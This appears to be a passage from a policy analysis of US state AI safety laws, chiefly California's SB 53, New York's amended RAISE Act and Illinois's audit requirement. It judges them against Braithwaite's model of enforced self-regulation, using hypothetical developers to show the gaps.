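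It also helps when the people who do the checking are exposed to the danger. Before each shift in a coal mine, a designated miner looks for hazards and records them in a book that government inspectors read. Braithwaite found that these examiners regularly recorded serious violations, though he assumed they left some out. The inspectors cited the company only if the hazard was still there when they arrived, so an examiner could record a problem without getting the company cited, as long as someone fixed it before they came. AI companies could copy that incentive fairly easily, but they can't copy the examiner's other reason for being careful, which is that he and his colleagues are about to work in the mine.

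## California's SB 53 and the duty to follow a framework no regulator approves

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, lets the state's Attorney General seek a fine from a large AI developer that breaks its own safety framework. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A framework binds the developer without any official's approval, and the law sets no level of safety that a framework must reach.

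The main duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before. California's legislators had originally wanted much stricter rules.

### The bill that Newsom vetoed

In 2024 the California Legislature passed SB 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53. SB 1047 also relied on safety protocols that developers would write themselves, without any agency's approval, but it would have held developers to a public standard as well. *SB 1047* would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as an attack with a weapon of mass destruction. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, they would also have had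 to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, which depends on what a careful person would have done in the same position.

The state would also have had several ways to check on developers, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Developers would have had to hire outside auditors, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance and set auditing standards. The Attorney General could have demanded developers' unredacted records. If a model caused death, injury or property damage, the fine could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train it for a first offence, and 30 per cent for later ones. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum fine for a first offence would have been at least $10 million.

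Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to the bill's scope. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, and he thought this could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also criticised it for applying strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He agreed that developers should adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face enforceable consequences, but he wanted any regulation to be based on evidence about what AI systems can do. He didn't mention the bill's audits or its duty of reasonable care. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, noted that many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, had strongly resisted the bill.

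The objection about scope is hard to reconcile with SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. SB 53 also selects models by computing power, and its main duties include a revenue test that exempts small companies. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups complained about this at the time, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. SB 53 was probably more acceptable to Newsom because it requires much less of the companies it covers.

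### The expert group and the missing audits

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published a draft in March 2025 and released the final version in June, after revising it in response to public comments (California Governor's Office, 2025).

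The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2025) based its recommendations on the principle of "trust but verify". It gave priority to public disclosure, partly because the tobacco industry had concealed its knowledge that smoking caused lung cancer. AI developers likewise know far more about the risks of their models than anyone else. The group also regarded third-party risk assessments as essential, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

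SB 53 adopts most of the advice on disclosure but very little on verification. For a few weeks, the bill included more verification. In its July analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed that an outside auditor check every year whether each developer was following its own protocol. The audits would have begun in 2030, to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow.

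Amendments in early September removed the audits. In its next analysis, the committee attributed this and many other cuts to opponents' concerns. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the revenue threshold for the main duties rose from $100 million to $500 million. The Attorney General lost the power to change which developers the law covers. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the Assembly then passed the bill 59 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8.

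The audits would still have measured each developer against its own rules, but the developer would no longer have been the only judge of whether it had followed them. They would not have started until 2030, so companies had little to fear from them in the near future. Dropping them therefore looks more like a concession on principle than a response to a practical problem.

### Ten matters to describe

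California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* sets out the central duty of SB 53, which is that a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish on its website a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten matters. For each one, the developer makes the decision most important for safety.

| Matter the framework must describe | What the developer decides |
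|---|---|
| 1. Incorporating national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices | Which of them to adopt, and how closely to follow them |
| 2. Defining and assessing capability thresholds for catastrophic risk | How high the thresholds are and which test results count as reaching them |
| 3. Applying mitigations in response to those assessments | Which safeguards to use and how strong to make them |
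| 4. Reviewing assessments and mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company | Who does the review and what would stop a release |
| 5. Using third parties to assess risks and mitigations | Whether to hire any, and what they may test |
| 6. Revisiting and updating the framework | What triggers an update, and when a model has changed enough to need a new public report |
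| 7. Securing unreleased model weights | Which kinds of thief to guard against |
| 8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | How closely to monitor models and what to do when something goes wrong |
| 9. Internal governance to ensure that all this happens | Whether the people who check are independent of management |
| 10. Managing risk from internal use, including from a model that gets around oversight | How often to test and how much risk to accept |

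The third matter requires a developer to describe how it approaches applying mitigations, but does not require it to apply adequate ones. Legislators understood this. The Assembly committee wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) contrasted SB 53 with a law "dictating safety standards".

The law defines the catastrophic risks that a framework must address as foreseeable and material risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. But the law does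 not specify how unlikely such an incident has to be before a developer may release the model. Developers could comply whether they accept a yearly chance of one in a hundred or one in a million.

An Attorney General could still argue that the text sets a minimum standard. The law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and a developer can be liable for failing to publish "a compliant document". A one-page statement that the company takes no precautions would be unlikely to qualify. The legislature also instructed courts to interpret the law liberally in favour of its purposes.

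That argument would probably rule out an empty framework but not a weak one. The law's stated purpose is transparency, and the Assembly committee understood it to require developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, which implies that they could answer "we don't" on at least some points. SB 1047 would have made due care a duty, but SB 53 mentions it only in the findings, where the legislature wrote that collective safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care". So SB 53 sets minimum contents for a framework but doesn't require a minimum level of safety.

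Even the minimum for contents became weaker as the bill progressed. The July draft required a developer to describe its procedures "in specific detail", including how far outsiders could reproduce its risk assessments. If releasing a model would pose a catastrophic risk, the developer had to publish its reasons for releasing it anyway. None of this is in the final law. Meanwhile, the words "comply with", which do not appear in the committee's summary of the July draft, joined "write" and "implement" in the main duty. (They may not have added much, since a company that ignores its framework has arguably failed to implement it.)

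Prosecutors in Braithwaite's accounting example relied on precise rules. Under SB 53, a developer can be fined for breaking its promises, but unfortunately no one can require those promises to be precise.

### Best practices and who sets them

The first topic a framework must cover looks like the most promising place to find an outside standard. National and international standards usually come from public agencies or large standards bodies, where developers are only one of the groups involved. But "industry-consensus best practices" reflect agreement among the companies that the law is supposed to regulate.

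The group is also tiny. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI as the only large one. Companies rarely publish how much computing power they use, so others may well have been over the threshold. Still, a consensus among so few competitors could amount to little more than what they all already do. In its findings, the legislature credits the major developers with having established safety frameworks as "an industry best practice."

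If most large developers come to treat two weeks of biology testing as enough, each can write in its framework that its testing follows industry consensus and cite the others as evidence. Each would then be judging itself by a standard that it and its competitors wrote, which is better than using its own standard only if one of them is willing to insist on more testing. They have commercial reasons not to, since longer tests delay everyone's products.

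The consensus could also push developers to do more. If every developer but one hires outside testers, that developer will be expected to explain why it doesn't, and embarrassment may lead it to catch up. But a developer may lawfully explain that it considered a practice and rejected it. For the reports that accompany new models, developers are "encouraged, but not required" under the law to match industry best practice.

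Braithwaite's coal-mining benchmark also came from the industry's own record, but a public agency would have held every company to it. California lets companies choose their own standards.

### Amending and redacting the framework

A developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". It may also change the framework at any other time. If the change is material, the developer has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

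This helps outsiders because a company can't quietly weaken a threshold. But the law sets no standard for a good justification, so "our competitors release models faster" would presumably be enough if it were true. A developer in California only has to tell the public after making a change, whereas Braithwaite's model required the agency to agree first.

The 30-day deadline for publishing changes also leaves a gap. Suppose a developer raises its biology threshold on 1 March, releases a model on 2 March that would have failed under the old threshold, and publishes the new framework on 31 March. The developer could argue that it met the deadline. The Attorney General could reply that a developer must comply with its *published* framework, so the old one still applied on 2 March. The text doesn't settle this. A cautious developer can avoid the dispute by publishing changes the day it makes them,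 so a win for the Attorney General would mainly affect careless companies.

Developers may also redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must say what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. Some redaction is sensible, because details of how a company guards its model weights could help someone steal them. But a developer might also claim that the exact score at which it would hold back a model is a trade secret. The public would then know that a limit exists but not whether the model exceeded it. SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General access to the unredacted protocol. SB 53 has no such provision, though the Attorney General could presumably obtain the text in a lawsuit.

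### What developers must tell the public and the state

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent of third-party involvement, and what else it did to follow its framework. It must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it has complied with its framework. This rule works much like the federal ban on deceptive privacy policies, except that the statement does not have to mislead consumers.

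SB 53 exempts statements made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions have to hold, so an honest but careless falsehood is still a violation. The exception covers only statements. If a developer sincerely misreads its own framework and skips a test, the exception may excuse its claim that it complied, but not its failure to run the test.

The law also covers models that a company uses internally, possibly for months before anyone outside sees them. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and report to the office. The July draft would have required developers to publish these assessments, but the final law keeps them confidential, partly because business groups feared that criminals or foreign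 governments might obtain them.

That fear is reasonable, but if the public can't read the summaries, the office is the only outside check on them. The law requires the office to review developers' reports of critical safety incidents, a narrow class of serious failures, but doesn't require it to review the internal-use summaries. The Institute for Law & AI found that the office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. An official who read an alarming summary could pass it to colleagues and ask the company questions, but might not be able to do much more.

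### Employees who report a breach

The working group had noticed a gap in existing whistleblower law. Many whistleblower laws cover only reports of illegal conduct. If a company released a model without following its own safety policy, the release might be dangerous but legal, and employees who reported it might have no protection.

SB 53 closes this gap by making it unlawful for a large developer to break its framework. As the Institute for Law & AI explained, California's general labour law then protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken its framework and reports this to a government agency. This protection may be the most valuable consequence of giving frameworks legal force, because an engineer at the company is much more likely than a lawyer in the Attorney General's office to discover that a promised test never took place.

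Protection is narrower when the company has broken no rule. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, who may report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. It isn't clear how many employees fit that description. Earlier drafts protected contractors, but they lost that protection in September, so it doesn't extend to outside testers, who may well be the first to see a dangerous result.

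Large developers must also set up a channel through which these safety employees can report concerns anonymously. The company must update an employee who reports a concern every month on its investigation, and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in them. If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, so the threat of a private lawsuit probably matters more.

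Braithwaite proposed requiring a company's compliance director to report being overruled. SB 53 doesn't require an employee in that position to speak up, but it allows them to and gives them some protection against being fired for it. Many would still keep quiet, especially if they hold a lot of shares in the company.

### Penalties

Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The penalty depends on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't explain how to count violations. If a developer skips a test its framework requires and then sells the model for six months, a court would have to decide whether it has committed one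 violation or many.

Only the Attorney General can enforce this law in court, so competitors, campaign groups and injured people can't sue under it, however clear the breach. The Attorney General's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff, including lawyers, analysts and secretaries, at about $2 million a year. It told legislators that it could not do the work without new money. Eight people could probably handle complaints and an occasional lawsuit, but they would struggle to also examine every framework closely enough to notice what developers had left vague.

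Business groups asked for an even weaker system, in which developers would have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing any penalty and the state would pursue only material failures. The legislature accepted neither request, so in principle even a technical breach can lead to a fine.

### A strict developer and a lax one

Aldgate and Bexley are hypothetical large frontier developers. Each has a new model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

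Aldgate's strict framework requires two outside laboratories to each test every new model for six weeks, comparing volunteers who plan the work with the model's help against volunteers who plan it without. Aldgate may release the model only if the helped group does no more than 10 per cent better in each laboratory. The first laboratory finishes and finds a 3 per cent improvement. The second is four weeks into its test, with similar results so far, when Aldgate learns that a rival is about to launch and releases its own model two weeks before the test is due to end.

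Under Bexley's framework, a model crosses the threshold if the company's safety director judges that an untrained person could use it to make a pandemic virus without other help. The framework commits Bexley to "appropriate" testing. Two employees spend an afternoon questioning the model and find that it answers better than most specialists. The director decides that an untrained person would still need help in the laboratory, so Bexley releases the model and publishes an accurate summary of what it did.

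Aldgate is liable because it promised two completed tests and completed only one. The Attorney General doesn't have to show that the model was dangerous, much as the government didn't have to show that Chrysler's cars exceeded the emission limits. If Aldgate claims in its public report that both laboratories finished, that is a second violation, and the good-faith exception doesn't protect a company that knew its claim was false.

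Bexley is almost certainly not liable, because it wrote a framework, followed it and told the truth. The Attorney General could argue that the framework is too thin to qualify, but it has a threshold, a test and a person who reviews the results, and the law doesn't require any of them to be good.

So the state can fine only the company with better evidence that its model is safe. Aldgate could also have avoided the fine fairly easily by lowering its standard before the release. If it had amended its framework to require testing by only one laboratory, and published the change with a sentence explaining that a second test rarely adds much, it could have released the same model on the same day without breaking any rule.

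SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place, so if Bexley's model contributed to an attack, victims could try to sue for negligence. But they could sue only after the harm had happened, and they would have to prove that Bexley's carelessness caused it. A Bexley employee could also report a specific and substantial danger, although the Institute for Law & AI doubts that the Attorney General has a clear mandate to act when nobody has broken the law. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have sued over the release itself, on the ground that the risk was unreasonable. Bexley would have disputed what "unreasonable" meant, but the dispute would at least have been about the model's danger.

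Supporters of SB 53 could fairly answer that the example leaves out the people who read the frameworks. Bexley publishes its framework on its website, where customers, journalists, job applicants and legislators can compare it with Aldgate's. Anthropic, which supported the bill, argued in a letter to the legislature that without it, developers could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. The law relieves that pressure on disclosure, because no large developer can now gain an advantage by publishing nothing. It does less for safety programmes, because Bexley can still save six weeks of testing on every model. Whether it loses customers or recruits by doing so depends on how much they care.

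### SB 53 against the checklist

SB 53 clearly has two of the nine elements of enforced self-regulation: developers must write rules, and the state can punish them for breaking those rules. Neither element makes the rules stricter, so the law is close to the kind described in the circularity objection. But unlike voluntary frameworks, it makes it riskier for developers to falsely claim compliance or secretly amend their rules.

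Braithwaite wanted a company to face a heavier penalty for having no rules than for breaking them, but SB 53 sets the same maximum for both. The law also doesn't move developers with poor rules to a stricter system. From 2027, California's Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers. Only the legislature can act on this advice, and the department doesn't have to review the quality of developers' frameworks.

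| Element | In SB 53? | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to write rules | Yes | Ten matters to describe, with no required level of detail |
| Public floor | No | The law defines catastrophic risk but not how much of it is acceptable |
| Ratification | No | Frameworks and amendments need no approval |
| Outside comment | No | Developers need not consult anyone before a framework takes effect |
| Internal compliance group | Barely | Developers describe their own governance, which need not be independent of management |
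| Duty to report overruling | No | Employees may report with some protection, but none of them has to |
| Public audit | No | Legislators removed the audits planned from 2030 |
| Punishment | Yes | Up to $1 million per violation, only at the Attorney General's suit |
| Defaults and escalation | No | No state-written rules replace a missing or weak framework |

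## New York and Illinois add a supervising office and outside auditors

California's Attorney General can fine a developer for breaking its safety framework, but no state official has a say in what the framework contains. New York and Illinois have since enacted most of the same text and added more oversight. Developers will pay for a New York state office that can make rules about their frameworks, and from 2028 Illinois will require them to hire an outside auditor every year.

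### The ban that New York repealed

New York's first version, which the legislature passed in 2025, went much further. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, required a large developer to implement a written "safety and security protocol" before deploying a frontier model. It also barred the developer from deploying a model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The model had to cause or materially enable the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by acting, with no meaningful human intervention, in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

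The ban set a legal minimum that applied whatever the developer's own protocol contained. A company could have fully followed a weak protocol and still broken the law by releasing the model. "Deploying" included the company's own use of a model, except for training and testing, so it could not have avoided the ban by using a dangerous model only in-house.

The first version also required the protocol to describe reasonable protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk of critical harm if the developer carried them out. New York's Attorney General could have cited this wording to argue that a protocol was too weak to count as one. California's definition sets no such standard.

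This minimum standard would have been rather hard to enforce, though. Opposing experts could argue over what was "unreasonable", as they do over whether accounts are "true and fair", and the legislature set no numerical limit of the kind Braithwaite wanted for coal mines. Cases involving misuse by a third party would have been especially hard to prove. If a terrorist used the model, the harm counted only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor in it, the terrorist's act was a foreseeable and probable consequence of that conduct, and a different design or better precautions could reasonably have prevented it. An Attorney General who sued before any attack would have had to show all this about an event that hadn't happened.

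But the state would have had strong remedies. The maximum fine would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the Attorney General could also have asked a court for an injunction. A developer about to launch its main product of the year would probably worry more about a court order stopping the launch than about either fine.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, a common arrangement in New York. The following month Senator Andrew Gounardes, the act's sponsor, introduced the amending bill, S8828. The bill (New York State Senate, 2026) replaced the whole article with a new one, much of it nearly word for word from SB 53. It became law in March 2026 and postponed the start to 1 January 2027.

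That rewrite removed the ban, the duty to put appropriate safeguards in place, and the power to seek an injunction under the act. Developers no longer have to show state officials an almost unredacted protocol on request, or keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The rewrite also cut the maximum fines by 90 per cent, to $1 million and $3 million.

The amending bill doesn't explain why it removed the ban. Its findings are mostly about transparency and, like California's, mention "due care" without requiring it. A wish to match California would explain most of the new wording, but it wouldn't fully explain the ban's removal, since New York departed from California's text elsewhere and could have kept the ban too.

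New York's rewrite dropped a limit on how much risk a developer may take, but it made some other duties stricter. Developers must now "comply with" their frameworks, where the first version only required them to "implement" a protocol. They must also report on the risks of internal use. The ban on false statements, which first covered only those made knowingly, now covers careless ones too.

### What "in detail" might change

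New York lists the same ten matters as SB 53, but it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one, while SB 53 requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them.

The difference could matter in court. A company that describes its approach to testing as "rigorous and proportionate" has arguably met California's requirement, but those words would be much harder to defend as a detailed description of how the company handles testing. Bexley, the hypothetical developer whose framework promises only "appropriate" testing, would face more legal risk in New York, where the Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to publish "a compliant document". California's legislators had dropped a similar phrase from SB 53.

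A detailed framework can still be a bad one. Bexley could write that two employees will question each new model for one afternoon, list the questions, and name the director who will read the answers. That detail would make Bexley easier to criticise, because a biologist could read the list and point out what is missing, and easier to fine if the employees did less testing than the framework promised.

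The larger penalty for repeat offences is a more modest change. A $3 million fine is 0.6 per cent of $500 million, the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer. The fine probably matters most to a company that would be embarrassed to be caught a second time.

### An office at the financial regulator

The amended act also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates New York's banks and insurers. Large developers share the office's costs, so New York has largely avoided the funding shortage that California's Department of Justice warned about.

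The fees that fund the office are compulsory and don't depend on its decisions, so it has less reason to worry about upsetting the handful of companies that pay them. A developer also can't avoid the fees just by moving its offices out of New York, because the act covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state.

Each large developer must file a disclosure statement with the office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, and must renew it every two years. The statement must list the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. The act gives the office no express power to refuse a statement because a model is dangerous, so filing is closer to registration than to getting a licence. A developer that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which would hardly deter a company of this size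 from releasing a model.

New York's office has slightly more control over reports on internal use. As in California, developers must send the state a summary of their risk assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule, but in New York the office must agree to the alternative schedule. The office must also consider passing summaries and incident reports to the Attorney General, who can sue only if the act has been breached.

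### Could the office come to approve frameworks?

Section 1429 of the amended act lets the office make rules "as needed" to implement the law. It also lets the office consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as requiring large developers to send their frameworks directly to the office.

The office could move in stages from receiving frameworks toward approving them. It could start by requiring developers to send in each framework and each amendment. Then it could define "in detail". For a biology threshold, a rule might require the framework to name the test, give the number of participants and state the score at which safeguards become mandatory. Officials would compare each framework with the rule, write to companies that fell short, and refer those that still did not comply to the Attorney General. Developers would soon show officials their drafts, much as mine operators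 consulted the mine safety agency before submitting unusual plans.

The department's staff have some experience supervising rules that companies write for themselves. Its 2017 cybersecurity regulation makes banks and insurers write their own security programmes, sets minimum contents for them, and requires an annual filing on compliance. However, the department had much broader statutory powers over those firms than section 1429 gives it over AI developers.

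An office that did all this would almost have the power to send back a vague framework. That would be an improvement on California's law, and it would help with the evasive drafting that worried Braithwaite. But the office still couldn't object that a precise threshold was too high.

The office would struggle to defend in court a rule requiring its approval before any framework or amendment takes effect. Such a rule would contradict the act, which allows a developer to publish a material change up to 30 days after making it. New York's courts also stop agencies from making policy that the legislature has not authorised. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health agency's limits on indoor smoking, partly because legislators had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on such limits. A developer challenging a limit on AI risk could make a stronger version of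 that argument, because New York's legislature agreed on such a limit and then repealed it.

So ratification in New York would probably need a new statute, as it did for the most dangerous oil depots. The office could ask for one in its reports to the governor and legislative leaders, which are due every year from 2028 and must include any changes to the act that it recommends.

### The Illinois audit

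Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state with such a law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The act keeps California's word "approaches" and has no equivalent of the phrase "in detail". Its main addition is a third-party audit, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the act as the only AI law in the United States that requires one.

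California's legislators had removed annual audits from SB 53 less than a year before. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, the Daily Herald reported. Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency had raised concerns about it. According to Rewind 93.5, a local news outlet, legislators responded by clarifying who may act as an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect confidential material. They also moved the starting date from 2027 to 2028.

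The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire a third party every year for an "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". Those requirements largely match SB 53's, including the duty to follow the framework. The auditor may see all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including anything the developer redacted for the public. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes and explains any material deviations, and recommends improvements to the developer's compliance processes.

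The Illinois act requires only a conformity audit, in which the auditor compares what the company did with what its framework and the law required. It does not require an adequacy audit, which would test whether following the framework would keep the risk acceptably low.

Aldgate, the hypothetical developer, released its model before a promised second test had finished. An auditor would compare the dates in the laboratory's contract with the release date and record a material deviation that the state might otherwise never have learned of. The Attorney General would then have something much like the compliance director's report that Braithwaite hoped prosecutors could put before a court.

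The auditor would find that Bexley had done everything its thin framework required. Bexley could then advertise its clean report, and customers who didn't know what the auditor had tested might well conclude that Bexley was the safer company.

The law firm Cooley (2026) wrote that the act moves regulation from documenting how developers manage risk towards demonstrating that their processes operate as intended. That description is accurate, and the change is useful because a safety framework protects people only if the developer follows it. But it would not catch the problem at Bexley, whose process operates exactly as the company intended.

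The auditor does judge quality in one area, the developer's internal controls. The report must assess these in detail, including whether the developer has appointed senior staff to implement the requirements and given them enough authority. An auditor could report that the safety director answers to the head of sales, or that nobody has ever delayed a release on the director's advice. Braithwaite wanted government inspectors to examine company compliance groups in much the same way.

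Audits may also discourage vague promises. Accountants' professional standards for this kind of work call for criteria that allow reasonably consistent measurement. A promise of "appropriate testing" doesn't meet that requirement, because one auditor might accept an afternoon of testing and another might demand a month. If auditors apply the same standards to frameworks, some may decline to certify compliance with a promise that vague. Others may accept it, and the developer can choose which auditor to hire.

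### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In Illinois the developer does both. The Illinois General Assembly tried to limit the conflict of interest this creates. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have relevant technical experience and disclose how it manages conflicts, and its lead auditor must sign the report.

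These rules prevent a developer and an auditor from making an explicit deal over one audit, but the developer hires an auditor again every year. An auditor that finds three deviations can lose the next contract to one that would have found none, without the developer having to give that as the reason. Auditing firms will have very few clients, so losing one could cost a firm a large part of its business. Auditors also don't need a state licence that they could lose, unlike the engineers who certify oil-spill plans.

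The developer also controls much of what others see. It may require the auditor to work on its premises and forbid taking notes or copies. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still make the redactions the act permits. Some secrecy is necessary, but the people best placed to sue the developer may have to rely on a text it has edited.

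In Illinois, a developer that skips the audit violates the act and faces the same maximum fines as in New York. An audit that finds a breach isn't a violation in its own right, so the Attorney General would still have to sue over the breach, and could disagree with the auditor about whether one occurred. Illinois also collects fees from large developers to pay for administering the act, but it doesn't give its agency a general rulemaking power like New York's.

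### California decides who may call themselves an auditor

In September 2026 California enacted two laws about AI auditors. Neither makes any developer hire one.

AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The auditor must report whether the company "has implemented and adhered to internal safety standards and protocols" within the audit's scope. This is again a conformity audit, although the auditor must also suggest, where appropriate, fixes for any deficiencies it finds.

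The company being audited may pay the auditor a reasonable fee. An auditor may not assess its own work or assign anyone to the audit who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. The rule on auditors moving to the company is weaker. Earlier drafts would have barred them from joining it for 12 months after an audit, but the final law only stops an individual from seeking or accepting a job there while the audit is under way. An auditor who hopes to work there later therefore has a reason to be lenient.

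The register is still more than Illinois has. Registered auditors must keep the documents behind their conclusions for ten years, and anyone can report misconduct. The state that keeps the register can investigate an auditor and remove it, after giving it a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. The auditor's livelihood therefore doesn't depend entirely on the client. However, the auditor gives its report to the company, and the law doesn't require either of them to publish it or send it to the state.

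SB 813 comes closer to addressing adequacy. By 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating some auditors as "independent verification organizations". The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines these organisations by their expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and identifying how to measure them. Such an organisation could tell Bexley that an afternoon of questions is not an adequate test for biological danger, but only if Bexley invited it in. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor, calls this a "voluntary flexible framework".

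A developer has one legal reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may treat an audit under a standard identified through SB 813 as relevant but not conclusive evidence. An early version of the bill offered developers much more protection. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), it would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify models. Courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Each body would have needed a plan for "acceptable mitigation of risk" and could have withdrawn certificates from models that failed its requirements.

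That was an adequacy scheme, and its large reward made it risky. Developers would have wanted the protection of a certificate with as little testing and delay as possible, and certifiers would have competed for their business. Under a later draft, a new state commission would have developed the standards instead. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes two of them, a "minimum compliance standard" and a more demanding "advanced safety standard". The final law has neither, so the state will approve assessors without setting a level of safety for them to apply. It will convene working groups to help identify standards, and the groups must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

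### Why adequacy is harder to audit

A conformity audit uses the developer's framework as its standard, but an adequacy audit requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable. If the law leaves that decision to the auditor, a private firm that the developer chose and pays sets the limit. The developer would no longer write its own standard, but it could look for an auditor whose standard it preferred.

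A bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require adequacy audits. The Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) says a licensed verifier would continually assess whether a very large developer's framework and precautions "achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The Commerce Department would set the qualifications for a licence. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, notes that the developer would still hire a verifier "of its choice". Limiting that choice to licensed verifiers is safer than leaving it open, especially if a verifier can lose its licence for approving weak frameworks.

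Adequacy audits would also make the auditor more dependent on the developer. A conformity auditor can do much of the work by reading records, but someone judging whether a framework is good enough may need to run the model at length, which is expensive. METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models when it investigated a security incident at the company in 2026. OpenAI provided the access free, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, and the model METR used belonged to the same family as one involved in the incident. The case shows that rules about fees cover only part of what a developer can give an evaluator or withhold, though it doesn't show that METR's findings were biased.

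### The checklist for New York and Illinois

| Element | RAISE Act as first passed | New York from 2027 | Illinois from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to write rules | Yes, with protections that would "appropriately reduce" risk | Yes, "in detail" | Yes, in California's words |
| Public floor | Yes, a ban on deployment that creates an unreasonable risk | No | No |
| Ratification | No | No, but the office may require developers to send frameworks in | No |
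| Outside comment | No | No | No |
| Internal compliance group | Barely: named senior staff, with no required independence | Barely, as in California | Barely, but the auditor assesses internal controls |
| Duty to report overruling | No | No | No, though the audit must explain material deviations |
| Public audit | No, but the state could read the protocol almost in full | No, though the office receives summaries on internal use | In part: a yearly conformity audit by a firm the developer chooses |
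| Punishment | Up to $10 million, then $30 million, plus injunctions | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Defaults and escalation | Higher fines for repeat violations only | Higher fines for repeat violations only | Higher fines for repeat violations only |

The entry for public audit in Illinois is generous, because a firm and the auditor it pays have even more reason to grow close than the firms and regulators that worried Ayres and Braithwaite. An auditor that answered to the state would fit the model better. Illinois could largely achieve this by letting its emergency management agency pick the auditor and pay it from the fees that developers already owe.

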